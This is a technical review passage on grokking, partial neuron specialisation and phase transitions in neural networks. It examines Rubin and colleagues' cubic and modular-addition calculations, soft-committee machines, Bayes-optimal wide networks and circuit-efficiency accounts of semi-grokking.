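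### Delayed generalisation with 600 examples

This is not yet grokking in the strict sense. Averaging over all inputs makes training error and test error the same quantity, so neither can lag behind the other. The theory also describes only the end of training, so its transition appears across networks trained at different noise levels rather than during a single training run.

In this theory, lowering the noise is equivalent to adding data, because n and σ² enter only as the ratio n/σ². This requires enough examples for the average to be accurate. With few examples, less noise can instead help a network fit the peculiarities of its training set, so the noise level at which the transition occurs does not give a critical dataset size for such networks.

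Rubin and colleagues added an experiment with only 600 training examples and 150 inputs. They lowered σ² to 0.05 and changed ε to −1.2, so that about 90% of the target's variance was cubic. To trigger the transition, they reduced the width from 2,800 neurons to 1,400 and then 700. Reducing the width increases A, which strengthens the pull on each neuron. At every width they trained 50 networks for 7 million passes through the data.

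In the widest networks, the distribution of overlaps had a single peak at zero. Two outer peaks appeared at 1,400 neurons and were more prominent at 700. At 700 neurons, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then fell sharply, as in grokking. The networks' fit to the cubic part kept improving on test inputs after it had levelled off on the training examples.

This experiment shows delayed generalisation and two kinds of neuron in the same networks, which the main theory can't do. But the two are linked only by a correlation across widths. Rubin and colleagues show when the test loss fell and what the neurons looked like, without following individual neurons through the fall. The networks also improved late on test inputs, so they may not have reached equilibrium. If some were still improving, their smaller peaks might have kept growing.

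Rubin and colleagues did not show hysteresis, and their minimum at zero overlap does not represent memorisation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) wrongly credits them with demonstrating hysteresis and with a potential that has one minimum for memorisation and one for generalisation. Bi and colleagues are more careful, and warn that neither delayed generalisation nor a sharp reorganisation establishes the order of a transition.

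### Is each network mixed?

The pooled histogram of overlaps, with 140,000 values at the base size, does not by itself show whether individual networks are mixed or some are specialised and others unspecialised.

In the theory, every neuron is an independent draw from the same distribution, given the shared discrepancy. If that discrepancy is nearly the same in every network, then 700 neurons from one network are as good a sample as 700 neurons from 700 networks, and pooling only reduces the statistical error. The feedback also works against all-or-nothing outcomes. If every neuron had specialised, little linear discrepancy would remain to keep them specialised, and if none had, the discrepancy would strongly push them all to specialise.

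This is a good reason to expect mixed networks, but it assumes much of what the histogram would need to show. The neurons are independent because the calculation drops the terms that would make the kernel vary between networks. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024), by a group that includes Ringel, keeps these fluctuations and finds that they let a network sample many different kernels. Ringel and colleagues add that differences between training sets must not dominate the average. They expect this condition to hold when networks perform well and learn similar features from each set, but near the transition performance is only beginning to improve, and a small difference in discrepancy can greatly change how many neurons specialise. They also say the field does not yet understand strong correlations between neurons, which may appear as networks become small relative to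 their data.

*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) independently derives the separation into single neurons for very wide, deep Bayesian networks, again with distributions that need not be normal. The remaining doubt is whether the separation holds for networks of a few hundred neurons close to a transition.

The existing data could reduce that doubt. To calculate error bars, Rubin and colleagues split the 200 networks into five groups of 40 and compared the groups' histograms. If 5% of all neurons had specialised independently, the share in each group would vary by only about 0.13 percentage points. If instead 5% of the networks had specialised completely and the rest not at all, it would vary by about 3.4 points. A histogram for each network would be better, because it would also show less extreme differences between networks.

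### How many neurons specialise

Members of the same group have since turned from the shape of the distribution to the number of specialised neurons. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate it by comparing two costs. An overlap near 1 is very unlikely under the prior, so each specialised neuron adds an amount proportional to d to the action. Having too few is also costly, because their outgoing weights must then be large to produce the required output. For M specialised neurons out of N, the total is proportional to

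dM + N/M,

which is lowest at M = √(N/d). This holds for standard scaling, without the extra factor χ. A network four times as wide should have twice as many specialised neurons, and so half the share. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel tested the prediction on erf networks with a purely cubic target, keeping the amount of data and the number of inputs fixed. The number of specialised neurons grew in proportion to √(N/d), as predicted.

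With mean-field scaling, where χ is proportional to N, the second term becomes N²/M and the best number of specialised neurons is N/√d. The specialised share is then 1/√d, which does not depend on the width N but still shrinks as the input dimension d grows.

In the original experiments, the share of specialised neurons needed to match the noise term also falls as the system grows. When the number of inputs doubles, the number of neurons quadruples, σ_a² halves and σ²/n falls to a quarter. The share needed therefore halves, from about 18 neurons in 700 to about 35 in 2,800. Rubin and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a randomly chosen neuron has a finite chance of being specialised. Given this scaling, "finite" must mean that the chance is not exponentially small, because it still falls towards zero as the system grows. The comparison with water is therefore less exact than it looks, since by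 the lever rule vapour's share of the mass does not depend on how much water there is.

The penalty on specialised neurons also gives a simpler explanation for partial specialisation. Once enough neurons carry the feature, the penalty for adding another outweighs its contribution. An erf network that has learned the target would then normally have a small specialised minority, not only in a narrow range near the transition.

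How a network divides the task among its neurons depends on the nonlinear function. An erf neuron's output cannot exceed 1, so producing a stronger signal takes more neurons or larger outgoing weights, whereas a ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit. When Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel trained ReLU networks to tell whether two inputs had the same sign, only a finite number of neurons specialised, and in wider networks their weights grew instead of their number. These networks still had two kinds of neuron, but it is hard to describe a handful of specialised neurons as a phase. In erf networks with two hidden layers, widening the first layer eventually moved the specialisation from the first layer to the second.

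The later papers are also more cautious about grokking. In 2023, Rubin and colleagues argued that grokking results from a first-order transition. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel later wrote that this finding suggests a potential link between specialisation and grokking, and they left the dynamics of learning to future work. Their method can fail when networks overfit, which may happen with mean-field scaling or very low noise. Ringel and colleagues also classify grokking as a dynamical property, which is outside the equilibrium theory that yields the mixed phase.

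## The mixed phase predicted for modular addition

Rubin and colleagues' second calculation, for modular addition, covers all three phases. Their equations imply a lever rule much like the one for water and steam. The equations also contain an algebraic slip that changes the numbers, and an assumption that lets one neuron carry many frequencies at once.

### One discrepancy for the whole table

Rubin and colleagues use the network Gromov studied, in which every hidden neuron squares its total input. They train it on all p² entries of the addition table modulo a prime p. The target for each output is 1 if it is the right answer and 0 otherwise, with 1/p subtracted so that the targets average to zero. As in the cubic problem, they assume that noisy training has reached equilibrium, with noise strength σ².

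The discrepancy in the cubic problem took two numbers to describe, but one is enough here because the addition table is so symmetric. Adding a fixed number to every a only relabels the answers, so the average network must fit all rows equally well. Multiplying every a and b by the same nonzero number also preserves the rule, and when p is prime it can turn any frequency into any other. At p = 7, for example, tripling the inputs turns a wave of frequency 1 into one of frequency 3. The average network must therefore fit all frequencies equally well. The number δ is the fraction of the target that the average network has not yet fitted, from 1 before any learning down to 0 for a perfect fit.

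### The action for one frequency

Any list of p weights is a sum of waves, one for each frequency plus a constant. A neuron has two such lists, one for the first number and one for the second. At every minimum of the action, a given frequency is equally strong in both, so one quantity F can describe it. F is the squared Fourier coefficient, which means that the wave's height is 2√F. Each frequency then contributes this amount to the neuron's action:

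p × [F − gF² + (γ/3)F³], with g = 2σ_a²δ²p²/(Nσ⁴).

Here N is the number of hidden neurons, and σ_a²/N is the variance that the outgoing weights would have without data. The first term comes from ordinary weight decay. The second comes from the discrepancy and makes neurons that carry the wave more probable. For large F the second term outgrows the first, so the probability would keep increasing with the size of the weights. Rubin and colleagues prevent this with the third term, an extra penalty of strength γ.

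When g is small, the only minimum is at F = 0, where the neuron does not carry the frequency. As g grows, a second minimum appears at a large F and sinks. The two are level when the bracket has the form F(1 − F/F₀)², which requires

F₀ = √(3/γ) and g₀ = √(4γ/3).

The published example has N = 1,000, p = 401, σ_a² = 0.002/N and γ = 0.0001. These values give F₀ = 173 and g₀ = 0.0115. A specialised neuron's wave is then about 26 high, compared with about 1 for a typical weight without data.

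The barrier between the two minima peaks at F = 58, where the action is about 10,300 higher than at either minimum. A neuron with random starting weights of variance 1 has an F of about 0.0025, and noise would in practice never carry it over the barrier. Even with nothing yet learned and the noise reduced to 0.176, the barrier would be about 5,000. The calculation gives the most probable states at equilibrium, but training with these settings might never reach them. Rubin and colleagues obtained their modular-addition results by solving the equations numerically, not by training networks.

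### Deriving the lever rule

While both states are common, their minima must stay almost exactly level, so feedback holds g at g₀. Noise and discrepancy enter g only through the ratio δ/σ². If the noise falls, the discrepancy must therefore fall in proportion:

δ = σ²/σ_c², with σ_c² = p√(2σ_a²/(N g₀)).

The mixture begins at the noise level σ_c², where δ is still 1.

The discrepancy also depends on λ, the strength of the kernel along the target, through δ = σ²/(λ + σ²). The two expressions agree only if

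λ = σ_c² − σ².

Every reduction in noise goes with an equal rise in the kernel, and that rise has to come from additional specialised neurons. If q is the share of neurons that carry a given frequency, the published equations give λ = σ_a²qF₀². Since F₀² is 3/γ, the share is

q = γ(σ_c² − σ²)/(3σ_a²).

The mixture ends when q reaches 1, at a noise level of σ_e² = σ_c² − 3σ_a²/γ. The share can therefore also be written as

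q = (σ_c² − σ²)/(σ_c² − σ_e²),

which has the same form as the liquid's share of the mass in a sealed vessel, (v_V − v)/(v_V − v_L), with noise in place of volume. Lowering the noise adds specialised neurons, just as compression adds liquid. F₀ stays constant throughout, just as liquid water keeps its density while its amount changes.

With the published settings, the mixture runs from a noise level of 0.236 down to 0.176:

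| Noise σ² | Fraction of the target missed, δ | Share of neurons carrying a given frequency, q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.236 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.227 | 0.96 | 15% |
| 0.206 | 0.87 | 50% |
| 0.191 | 0.81 | 75% |
| 0.176 | 0.75 | 100% |

Rubin and colleagues report that the mixed phase begins at about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The lower limits agree, but the upper limits differ by more than the finite size of the table can explain, since at p = 401 the edges of the mixture are blurred by only a few millionths in σ².

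The difference probably comes from how the mixed phase is defined. At a noise level of 0.237, the action of the specialised state is still more than 1,100 above that of the unspecialised state. The gap collapses at 0.236 and is about 3 by 0.227. Rubin and colleagues start the mixed phase where the gap is "within O(1)", or of order one, which could include a gap of 3. They also report a discrepancy of 0.7 at the end of the mixed phase. The equations give 0.75 there and reach 0.7 only at a noise level of about 0.16, so the published figure may be rough.

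The average output is (1 − δ) times the target, so it is highest at the right answer whenever the discrepancy δ is below 1. A discrepancy of 0.75 therefore does not mean an accuracy of 25%. An individual network's output fluctuates around this average, so the network may make mistakes, but the theory does not predict middling accuracy in the mixed phase.

### A missing factor

The published equation for λ omits a factor of 4p², which is about 643,000 in this example. The factor appears in the paper's derivation of the action, which uses the same kernel element. The same discrepancy arises for an unspecialised network, where the paper's explicit formula for the kernel gives a strength of 4σ_a² along the target, but the equation for λ gives σ_a²/p².

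With the factor restored, the share becomes

q = γ(σ_c² − σ²)/(12σ_a²p²).

The mixture still begins at 0.236, and the discrepancy still falls in proportion to the noise. The share still rises linearly, but so slowly that, with the published settings, it stays below 0.001% even at zero noise. The lower limit of 0.176 and the fully specialised phase both disappear.

These settings are therefore a poor illustration of the theory. The network has 1,000 neurons and 200 distinct frequencies, and the corrected formula predicts that at most about one of the 200,000 neuron-frequency combinations is specialised. The theory replaces the kernel with its average over many neurons, an approximation that is unreliable when fewer than one neuron, on average, carries each frequency.

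The argument could still hold for much larger networks. In the scaling that Rubin and colleagues use, doubling p means using 16 times as many neurons and a quarter of the noise. The corrected share then falls to a quarter of its previous value, while the number of neurons carrying each frequency quadruples. As in the cubic problem, the specialised neurons would grow in number but make up a vanishing fraction of the network.

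### Many frequencies in one neuron

The share q refers to a single frequency. Because the action is a sum of separate terms, a neuron that carries frequency 14 is just as likely as any other neuron to carry frequency 35.

At the published starting point, where q is 15%, the average neuron would carry 30 of the 200 frequencies, and the chance that a neuron carried none would be about 1 in 10¹⁴. The mixture would therefore consist of neurons that had each specialised in some frequencies and not in others, with no population of target-agnostic neurons.

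In the published third phase, where q is 100%, every neuron would carry all 200 waves at the same height and with random phases, so their sum would look like random noise. Such a neuron responds to useless combinations, such as frequency 14 in the first number with frequency 35 in the second, as strongly as to the matching ones that modular addition requires. The kernel would treat all 160,000 combinations alike, as it did before any neuron specialised. Rubin and colleagues note that an unspecialised network with such a kernel needs on the order of p² examples, which is in effect the whole table. In this model, full specialisation would therefore not help a network fill in blank cells.

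The corrected factor leads to the opposite extreme, where almost no neuron would carry any frequency. About one in a thousand would, and nearly all of those would carry a single frequency. This is closer to the picture of droplets in a vapour. The weights of a single-frequency neuron would also match the cosine weights of Gromov's solution, which Rubin and colleagues identify with their specialised state.

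Neither version resembles the networks that researchers have trained on the full table. If frequencies are independent, at most 37% of neurons can carry exactly one frequency, whatever the value of q. But in the experiment by He and colleagues, all 512 neurons carried exactly one, and their waves had nearly the same height, so no unspecialised group remained. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports one frequency per neuron on a generalised form of modular addition, with the frequencies spread almost evenly over the neurons.

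Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, measured the fraction of each neuron's Fourier power in its strongest frequency. This fraction was almost exactly 1 in a network with squaring neurons and about 0.9 in a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay.

They also explain why neurons settle on one frequency. Their analysis concerns the margin, the right answer's lead over the best wrong one. Each frequency contributes to the margin separately, as in the action of Rubin and colleagues, but the neuron has a limited total weight to divide among frequencies. A frequency's contribution is the product of three wave heights, two for the incoming weights and one for the outgoing weights. If the neuron splits its weight evenly between two frequencies, each wave shrinks by a factor of √2, so the two together contribute only 71% as much as a single frequency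 would.

Morwani and colleagues prove that for a network of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, in every solution with the largest possible margin, each neuron has one frequency and the network as a whole uses all of them. The proof applies to the full addition table and to a particular measure of weight size, so it doesn't cover every training method.

Rubin and colleagues chose their extra penalty so that frequencies would not compete. It limits each frequency separately, so adding one to a neuron does not tighten the limit on the others. They say that a sum of the sixth powers of the weights would be a more natural penalty, and that an approximate analysis of such a penalty gave qualitatively similar results, but they give no numbers for it.

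The more natural penalty would make frequencies compete. If a neuron carries two waves of equal height and typical frequencies, the sum of the sixth powers of its weights is about ten times the total for two neurons with one wave each of the same height, because the waves reinforce each other at some inputs and the sixth power magnifies those peaks. This would favour single-frequency neurons but also change the lever rule. If each neuron can carry only one of 200 frequencies, the average share per frequency in a fully specialised network is 0.5%, not 100%. In their later work, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel still list interactions between several features as an open problem.

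Single-frequency neurons can also result from the course of training. He and colleagues prove that a neuron's starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, find that the leading interactions during training affect each frequency almost separately, yet neurons still end up with few frequencies. So the frequencies may be nearly independent early in training and still end up unequal. An equilibrium calculation can't capture this, because at equilibrium the starting weights no longer matter.

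The single-frequency pattern has exceptions. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, trained a network with one ReLU neuron on the full table without weight decay. From some starting weights, the neuron switches off permanently. From others, it stays active but learns only one cell, even though training covers the whole table. In the symmetric versions of both cases, its Fourier power is eventually spread evenly over all frequencies. A lone neuron can't solve modular addition, so this is weak evidence of how often such neurons occur in wide networks.

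### No cells held back

Rubin and colleagues treat δ as a measure of test error and regard its fall in the mixed phase as a form of grokking. But training error and test error are the same quantity here, as in the cubic calculation, so one cannot fall later than the other.

Gromov's experiments do show a delay. In one run, trained on 49% of the table, the network first fitted its training cells without any periodic structure in its weights, and that structure formed later. The full-table theory has no counterpart to this memorising stage.

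The range of noise levels also does not translate into a range of training fractions. In the cubic problem, less noise has the same effect as more data, but here the data is fixed at p² cells. Removing cells would break the symmetries that reduce the discrepancy to a single number, because shifting the rows of a table with gaps moves the gaps. The discrepancy could then differ between frequencies, and between training and blank cells, so the lever rule above would no longer follow.

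## Solved models in which some hidden neurons specialise before others

In the cubic problem, all the neurons shared one feature, and each neuron that specialised left less for the others to learn. Physicists have also solved models in which each neuron has its own feature. These networks can settle with only some neurons specialised too, but they do so because their neurons differ from one another.

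### A student and a teacher

The models pair a teacher network with a student network of the same shape. The teacher has fixed random weights and labels the examples that the student learns from. Comparing a student neuron's incoming weights with those of the teacher's neurons shows what that student neuron has learned.

The classic solved model is the committee machine, in which all hidden neurons have the same outgoing weight. With little data, every student neuron overlaps equally with every teacher neuron, so the hidden layer approximates the teacher's average. The review *Neural networks* (2023) notes that a machine in this state behaves the same as a linear model. With more data, each student neuron aligns with one teacher neuron.

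Schwarze and Hertz (1993), in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, found that the test error of machines with very many hidden neurons drops abruptly when the neurons specialise. Hertz and Schwarze (1993), in *Generalization in large committee machines*, used an approximate calculation to show that the unspecialised state remains metastable however large the training set is.

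Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, give equations for any number K of hidden neurons. They assume that all student neurons behave alike, which leaves three overlaps. R is a student neuron's overlap with its own teacher neuron, S its overlap with each of the other teacher neurons, and C the overlap between two student neurons. If the neurons apply the S-shaped function erf, the expected test error is

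ε = 1/3 + ((K − 1)/π) × [arcsin(C/2) − 2 arcsin(S/2)] − (2/π) arcsin(R/2).

A perfect copy of the teacher has R = 1 and S = C = 0, which gives an error of zero. Few settings of the weights come close to that, however. The logarithm of the number of settings with given overlaps, per input and up to a constant, is

s = ½ ln[1 + (K − 1)C − (R + (K − 1)S)²] + ((K − 1)/2) ln[1 − C − (R − S)²].

At equilibrium the overlaps minimise αKε − s, where α is the number of training examples per incoming weight, divided by the strength of the training noise. The equations are exact when the noise is strong and there are enough examples to compensate. Training and test error are then equal, so these models have no grokking delay.

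### Which transitions jump

The case of very large K can be worked out by hand. The student fits the teacher's average almost immediately, which makes C negligible and leaves only Δ = R − S, the degree of specialisation. Up to a constant, the quantity to minimise is, per neuron,

(α/π) × [Δ − 2 arcsin(Δ/2)] − ½ ln(1 − Δ²).

The first term is the reduction in error, and the second is the penalty for being in a rare state. For small Δ they are roughly −αΔ³/(24π) and Δ²/2. The squared term is larger in magnitude when Δ is small enough, so the unspecialised state is a local minimum at every α. A second minimum appears at α = 61.0, near Δ = 0.6, and becomes the lower of the two at α = 69.1. At that point Δ jumps from 0 to about 0.76, and the error falls from 0.0150 to 0.0089.

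With two hidden neurons, exchanging R and S changes nothing, and specialisation grows continuously from zero at α = 23.7. With three or more, the transition is discontinuous. With five, the specialised state appears at α = 44.3 and becomes favoured at 46.6, while the unspecialised minimum lasts until 62.8. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (Oostwal, Straat and Biehl, 2019) reports that a state with R below S then replaces this minimum. That state also generalises poorly, and it persists at every larger α.

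Oostwal, Straat and Biehl also replaced the S-shaped function with ReLU and found a continuous transition for every K. It occurs at α = 6.1 for two neurons, 6.2 for ten and 2π for very many. With very many neurons, the leading term in the reduction in error is −αΔ²/(4π). The term opposing specialisation is also quadratic in Δ, so beyond α = 2π even the slightest specialisation is favoured. The transition differs from the S-shaped case because ReLU has a quadratic component, which an odd function such as erf lacks.

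Both results extend beyond strong noise. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* reports a jump for S-shaped units at several noise levels. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, calculate that the ReLU transition is continuous at any noise level. Without noise, the transition occurs at about 0.57 examples per incoming weight. They assume a symmetric solution and leave open whether it is stable against less symmetric ones.

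Simulations of small networks agree with this account. Oostwal and colleagues trained networks with 50 inputs and four hidden neurons, starting some near one competing state and the rest near the other. The two groups ended with clearly different errors when the hidden neurons had S-shaped activations, but with very similar errors when they used ReLU.

In these calculations, coexistence means that the whole network has two possible states. The calculations assume that all neurons behave alike, which rules out a mixture of specialised and unspecialised neurons within one network, though Oostwal and colleagues expect partly specialised states in large networks.

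A histogram of overlaps can nevertheless look like a mixture of specialised and unspecialised neurons when every neuron has specialised. Biehl and colleagues simulated a machine in which all four hidden neurons had specialised, and found about three times as many overlaps in the peak at S as in the peak at R. The peak at S was larger because it contained each neuron's overlaps with the three features that belonged to other neurons. When a target has several features, a count of specialised neurons should therefore use only each neuron's largest overlap.

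### Neurons with unequal outgoing weights

*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) drops the condition that all outgoing (readout) weights are equal. Its networks are also much wider, with the number of hidden neurons proportional to the number of inputs. "Near interpolation" means that there are about as many training examples as weights. The student is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it is given the distributions from which the teacher's weights and the label noise were drawn and makes the best possible use of the data.

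A teacher neuron with a large readout weight strongly influences the labels, so the student needs less data to find its incoming weights. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, tested this on networks with 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons. The readout weights took the values ±3/√5 and ±1/√5 equally often. The 50 neurons with the larger readouts specialised first, and the other 50 specialised only at around 200,000 examples. Between the two transitions, half the network was specialised at equilibrium.

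When all readout weights are equal, the theory predicts a single transition in which almost all neurons specialise together. When the weights follow a normal distribution, neurons with large readout weights specialise first, and those with smaller weights gradually follow as the data increase. In a network with two hidden layers, first-layer neurons can specialise at different amounts of data even when the readout weights are equal, because the random second-layer weights give them unequal influence on the output.

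A simpler derivation by Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, gives the condition for each neuron. It applies to functions without a quadratic component and is not a rigorous proof. Neuron i, with readout weight vᵢ, has the signal-to-noise ratio

λᵢ = (n/d) × vᵢ² / (σ² + ε),

where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, σ² the variance of the label noise and ε the student's remaining error. The error belongs in the denominator because whatever the student has not learned acts as extra noise. The overlap Φᵢ between the student's and the teacher's incoming weights is the value of Φ that maximises

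λᵢ g(Φ) + Φ + ln(1 − Φ).

The function g gives the correlation between the outputs of two neurons with overlap Φ. The overlaps in turn determine the error,

ε = Σ vᵢ² [g(1) − g(Φᵢ)],

and the equations have to hold together.

Take a cubic activation function for which g(Φ) = Φ³. The maximum then lies at zero until λ reaches about 1.46, where Φ jumps to about 0.65. Suppose that half the neurons have readout weights three times as large as the rest, as in the test with four values. Scale the readouts so that their squares add up to 1, and set σ² to 0.1. For a network with k hidden neurons, the equations have one solution at each of these amounts of data:

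| Examples per incoming weight, n/(kd) | Overlap of neurons with large readouts | Overlap of neurons with small readouts | Error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

At one example per incoming weight, λ is about 4.5 for the neurons with large readouts and 0.5 for the others. Neither group is near the threshold, and each has one clearly favoured state. The network is half specialised at equilibrium without any mechanism that keeps two minima equally deep.

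The feedback also runs in the opposite direction from that in the theory of Rubin and colleagues. A neuron that learns its own feature lowers ε, which raises λ for every other neuron and makes it easier for them to specialise. Neurons with equal readouts therefore tend to either all specialise or all remain unspecialised.

This kind of partial specialisation can still resemble the lever rule. If the readout weights fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, Nguyen and Barbier's scaling law implies that quadrupling the data doubles the number of specialised neurons, until all have specialised. A specialised share that rises steadily with the amount of data therefore does not prove that there is a mixed phase.

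### The time needed to specialise

In most of the simulations that confirm these equilibria, Barbier and colleagues started the student close to the teacher's weights. They sampled its weights using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through the possible weight settings much as a ball rolls over a landscape. From random weights, the sampler quickly reached the error of the unspecialised state and stayed there. When the readouts were equal or took the four values, the time it took to leave this plateau grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Adam, a standard training method, showed the same pattern. For normally distributed readouts, the tests were inconclusive about whether specialisation is as hard to reach.

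ReLU networks get stuck as well, although the ReLU committee machine has a continuous transition. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, report a discontinuous transition for these wide networks. The transition is probably discontinuous because, with so much data, the student can learn the quadratic part of the target as a whole without aligning any single neuron, so a small first step towards specialisation no longer improves its fit to that part.

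Even very small networks can also show a gap between what could be learned from the data and what an algorithm learns. *The committee machine* (2018) considers a teacher network with two hidden neurons and weights of +1 or −1. An ideal student could copy the teacher perfectly from about 2.0 examples per input dimension, but a fast message-passing algorithm needed about 3.0.

A trained network may therefore have fewer specialised neurons than it would at equilibrium. When Nguyen and Barbier trained students with Adam, roughly 5% of the features, those with the smallest readouts, remained unlearned even with enough data to learn them all. They suggest that Adam may need a higher signal-to-noise ratio than an ideal student, or that training settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs may be responsible, but their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

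### Telling unequal neurons from a mixture

The overlaps alone do not show why only some neurons have specialised. In the worked example, a histogram of the overlaps at one example per incoming weight would have equally large peaks at 0 and 0.92, but a mixture of identical neurons might produce the same peaks.

To decide whether unequal readouts are the cause, an experimenter can compare neurons with the same outgoing weight. If they are, these neurons should be all specialised or all unspecialised, except close to the threshold. In a mixture of identical neurons, some should be specialised and others not. The experimenter has to fix the outgoing weights before training. Otherwise, a neuron that specialises tends to acquire a larger outgoing weight, so specialisation and outgoing weight would be correlated even in a true mixture.

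Barbier and colleagues sorted neurons by readout weight but plotted only the average overlap for each value, which can hide a mixture of specialised and unspecialised neurons. A histogram of the overlaps at each readout value would reveal it.

Repeated runs offer a second check. With 100 neurons and fixed, unequal readouts, the same 50 should specialise in every run, whereas in a half-specialised mixture of identical neurons, each neuron should specialise in about half the runs. This check requires starting weights that don't favour the predicted neurons. Nguyen and Barbier began their sampling runs with the neurons that the theory counts as learnable already set to the teacher's weights, and the others random. Barriers could have kept the same neurons specialised even if this was not the equilibrium. A stricter test would start with the wrong neurons specialised and check whether the predicted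 ones replace them, although the exponential waiting times may limit it to small networks.

In modular addition, the target gives no reason for such a ranking, because every frequency plays the same role in the full addition table. Any lasting inequality between neurons would have to come from something else, such as their starting weights or which table cells are used for training.

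## Semi-grokking: transformers that stop at middling test accuracy

The solved models predict partial specialisation in the weights of individual neurons. In a trained transformer, the first visible sign of a divided network would probably be semi-grokking, a delayed rise in test accuracy that stops at a middling level. Varma and colleagues predicted semi-grokking from their theory of circuit efficiency, then found it in transformers trained on modular addition. Their theory allows a lasting mixture of memorising and generalising circuits, but this mixture does not behave like coexisting liquid and vapour and need not involve two kinds of neuron.

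### The cost of a circuit

A transformer gives each candidate answer a score, or logit. The training loss depends on how far the right answer's logit exceeds the others. Once a network gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by the same factor above 1 lowers the loss. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises, so training settles where the reduction in loss from larger logits balances the penalty. A circuit is therefore more efficient if it needs a smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) to produce a given logit.

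Varma and colleagues argue that adding training examples cannot, on average, make a network more efficient. A network that already answers a new example correctly can stay as it is, but one that doesn't needs extra weight to store the answer. So only memorising should require more weight as the dataset grows. With fewer than five examples, memorising presumably requires less weight than generalising, so the critical dataset size should lie above that. A task with few possible inputs may have no critical size, because memorising could require less weight even when the dataset includes every input.

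Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion, so it should speed up the move from one circuit to the other but leave the critical dataset size unchanged. The effect on speed is moderate in the runs Kataria fitted, where halving the weight decay lengthens the time to grok by about 56%.

### Measuring efficiency

To measure the efficiency of each kind of circuit separately, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers, with 512 hidden neurons and p = 113, that contained only one kind as far as possible. To get memorising circuits, they trained on randomly labelled examples. To get generalising circuits, they used large training sets and checked that the cosine waves of the general rule made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the seed, dataset size and weight decay, then compared networks with similar logits.

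Average efficiency matched the predictions, but individual networks varied widely. Some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones. Across all the generalising networks, a larger norm was not associated with larger logits. The expected association appeared only among networks with the same seed and dataset size.

Random labels may also overstate how hard it is to memorise real sums. In the real table, a cell and its mirror image have the same answer, so a network can store it once for both, whereas two random labels usually differ. This should matter little at a training fraction of 12%, because only about one in eight training cells has its mirror image in the training set.

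### When both circuits survive

Whether both circuits can last near the break-even point depends on how a circuit's parameter norm grows with its strength. Varma and colleagues study this in a toy model with one generalising circuit and one memorising circuit. Each circuit is a fixed lookup table multiplied by an adjustable weight w. On training examples, both tables give the right answer a logit of 1 and every other answer 0. On test examples, the generalising table does the same, but the memorising table gives its 1 to a wrong answer.

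A circuit has norm P when w = 1, and norm w^(1/κ)P at other strengths. The number κ describes how fast logits grow with the weights. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no constant terms, for example, doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by 2^κ. Training minimises

training error + (λ/q) × Σ (w^(1/κ)P)^q,

where the sum runs over the circuits, λ is the strength of weight decay, and q is 2 for ordinary weight decay. The solution, which Varma and colleagues prove for any number of circuits as Theorem D.4, has two cases:

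- If κ is at least q, only the most efficient circuit keeps any weight.
- If κ is below q, every circuit keeps some weight, in proportion to P^(−qκ/(q−κ)).

In the proof, all the circuits give identical logits on the training examples, so the training error depends only on the sum of their weights. The remaining problem is to divide that sum so that the total penalty is as small as possible. A circuit's penalty is proportional to P^q w^(q/κ). If κ is above q, doubling w less than doubles the penalty, so the total is smallest when one circuit has all the weight. If κ is below q, doubling w more than doubles the penalty, and the first bit of weight on an unused circuit adds almost nothing. The total is then smallest when a little extra weight would add the same penalty on every circuit, and this condition gives the formula.

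In their simulation of grokking, Varma and colleagues set κ = 1.2 and q = 2, with a norm of 1 for the generalising circuit and 2 for the memorising one. Each circuit's optimal weight is proportional to its norm raised to the power −(2 × 1.2)/(2 − 1.2) = −3, so the generalising circuit has eight times the weight of the memorising one. The memorising circuit still has a ninth of the total weight, although its norm is twice as large. Using both circuits gives a weight-decay penalty about 7.5% lower than producing the same training logits with the generalising circuit alone.

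### A smooth mixture instead of a lever rule

More data raises the memorising circuit's norm while the generalising circuit's norm stays the same. The theorem then gives the generalising circuit's share of the total weight, for q = 2:

| Memorising norm divided by generalising norm | Share at κ = 1.2 | Share at κ = 1.8 | Share at κ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 11% | 0.0004% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 34% | 2% | 0% |
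| 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 0% or 100% |
| 1.25 | 66% | 98% | 100% |
| 2.00 | 89% | 99.9996% | 100% |

At κ = 1.2, both circuits are present at every dataset size, and their shares change smoothly as the dataset grows. The loss has only one minimum, which moves with dataset size. In a sealed vessel, by contrast, the mixture begins and ends at definite points, and between them two separate minima stay equally deep. At κ = 1.8, most of the change happens in a narrow range of dataset sizes and might look like a jump in an experiment, but the loss still has a single minimum.

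In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2024), Varma also predicted from the case of small κ that some memorisation would remain even in networks with plenty of data. This would leave a small gap between training and test performance, which Varma said does exist.

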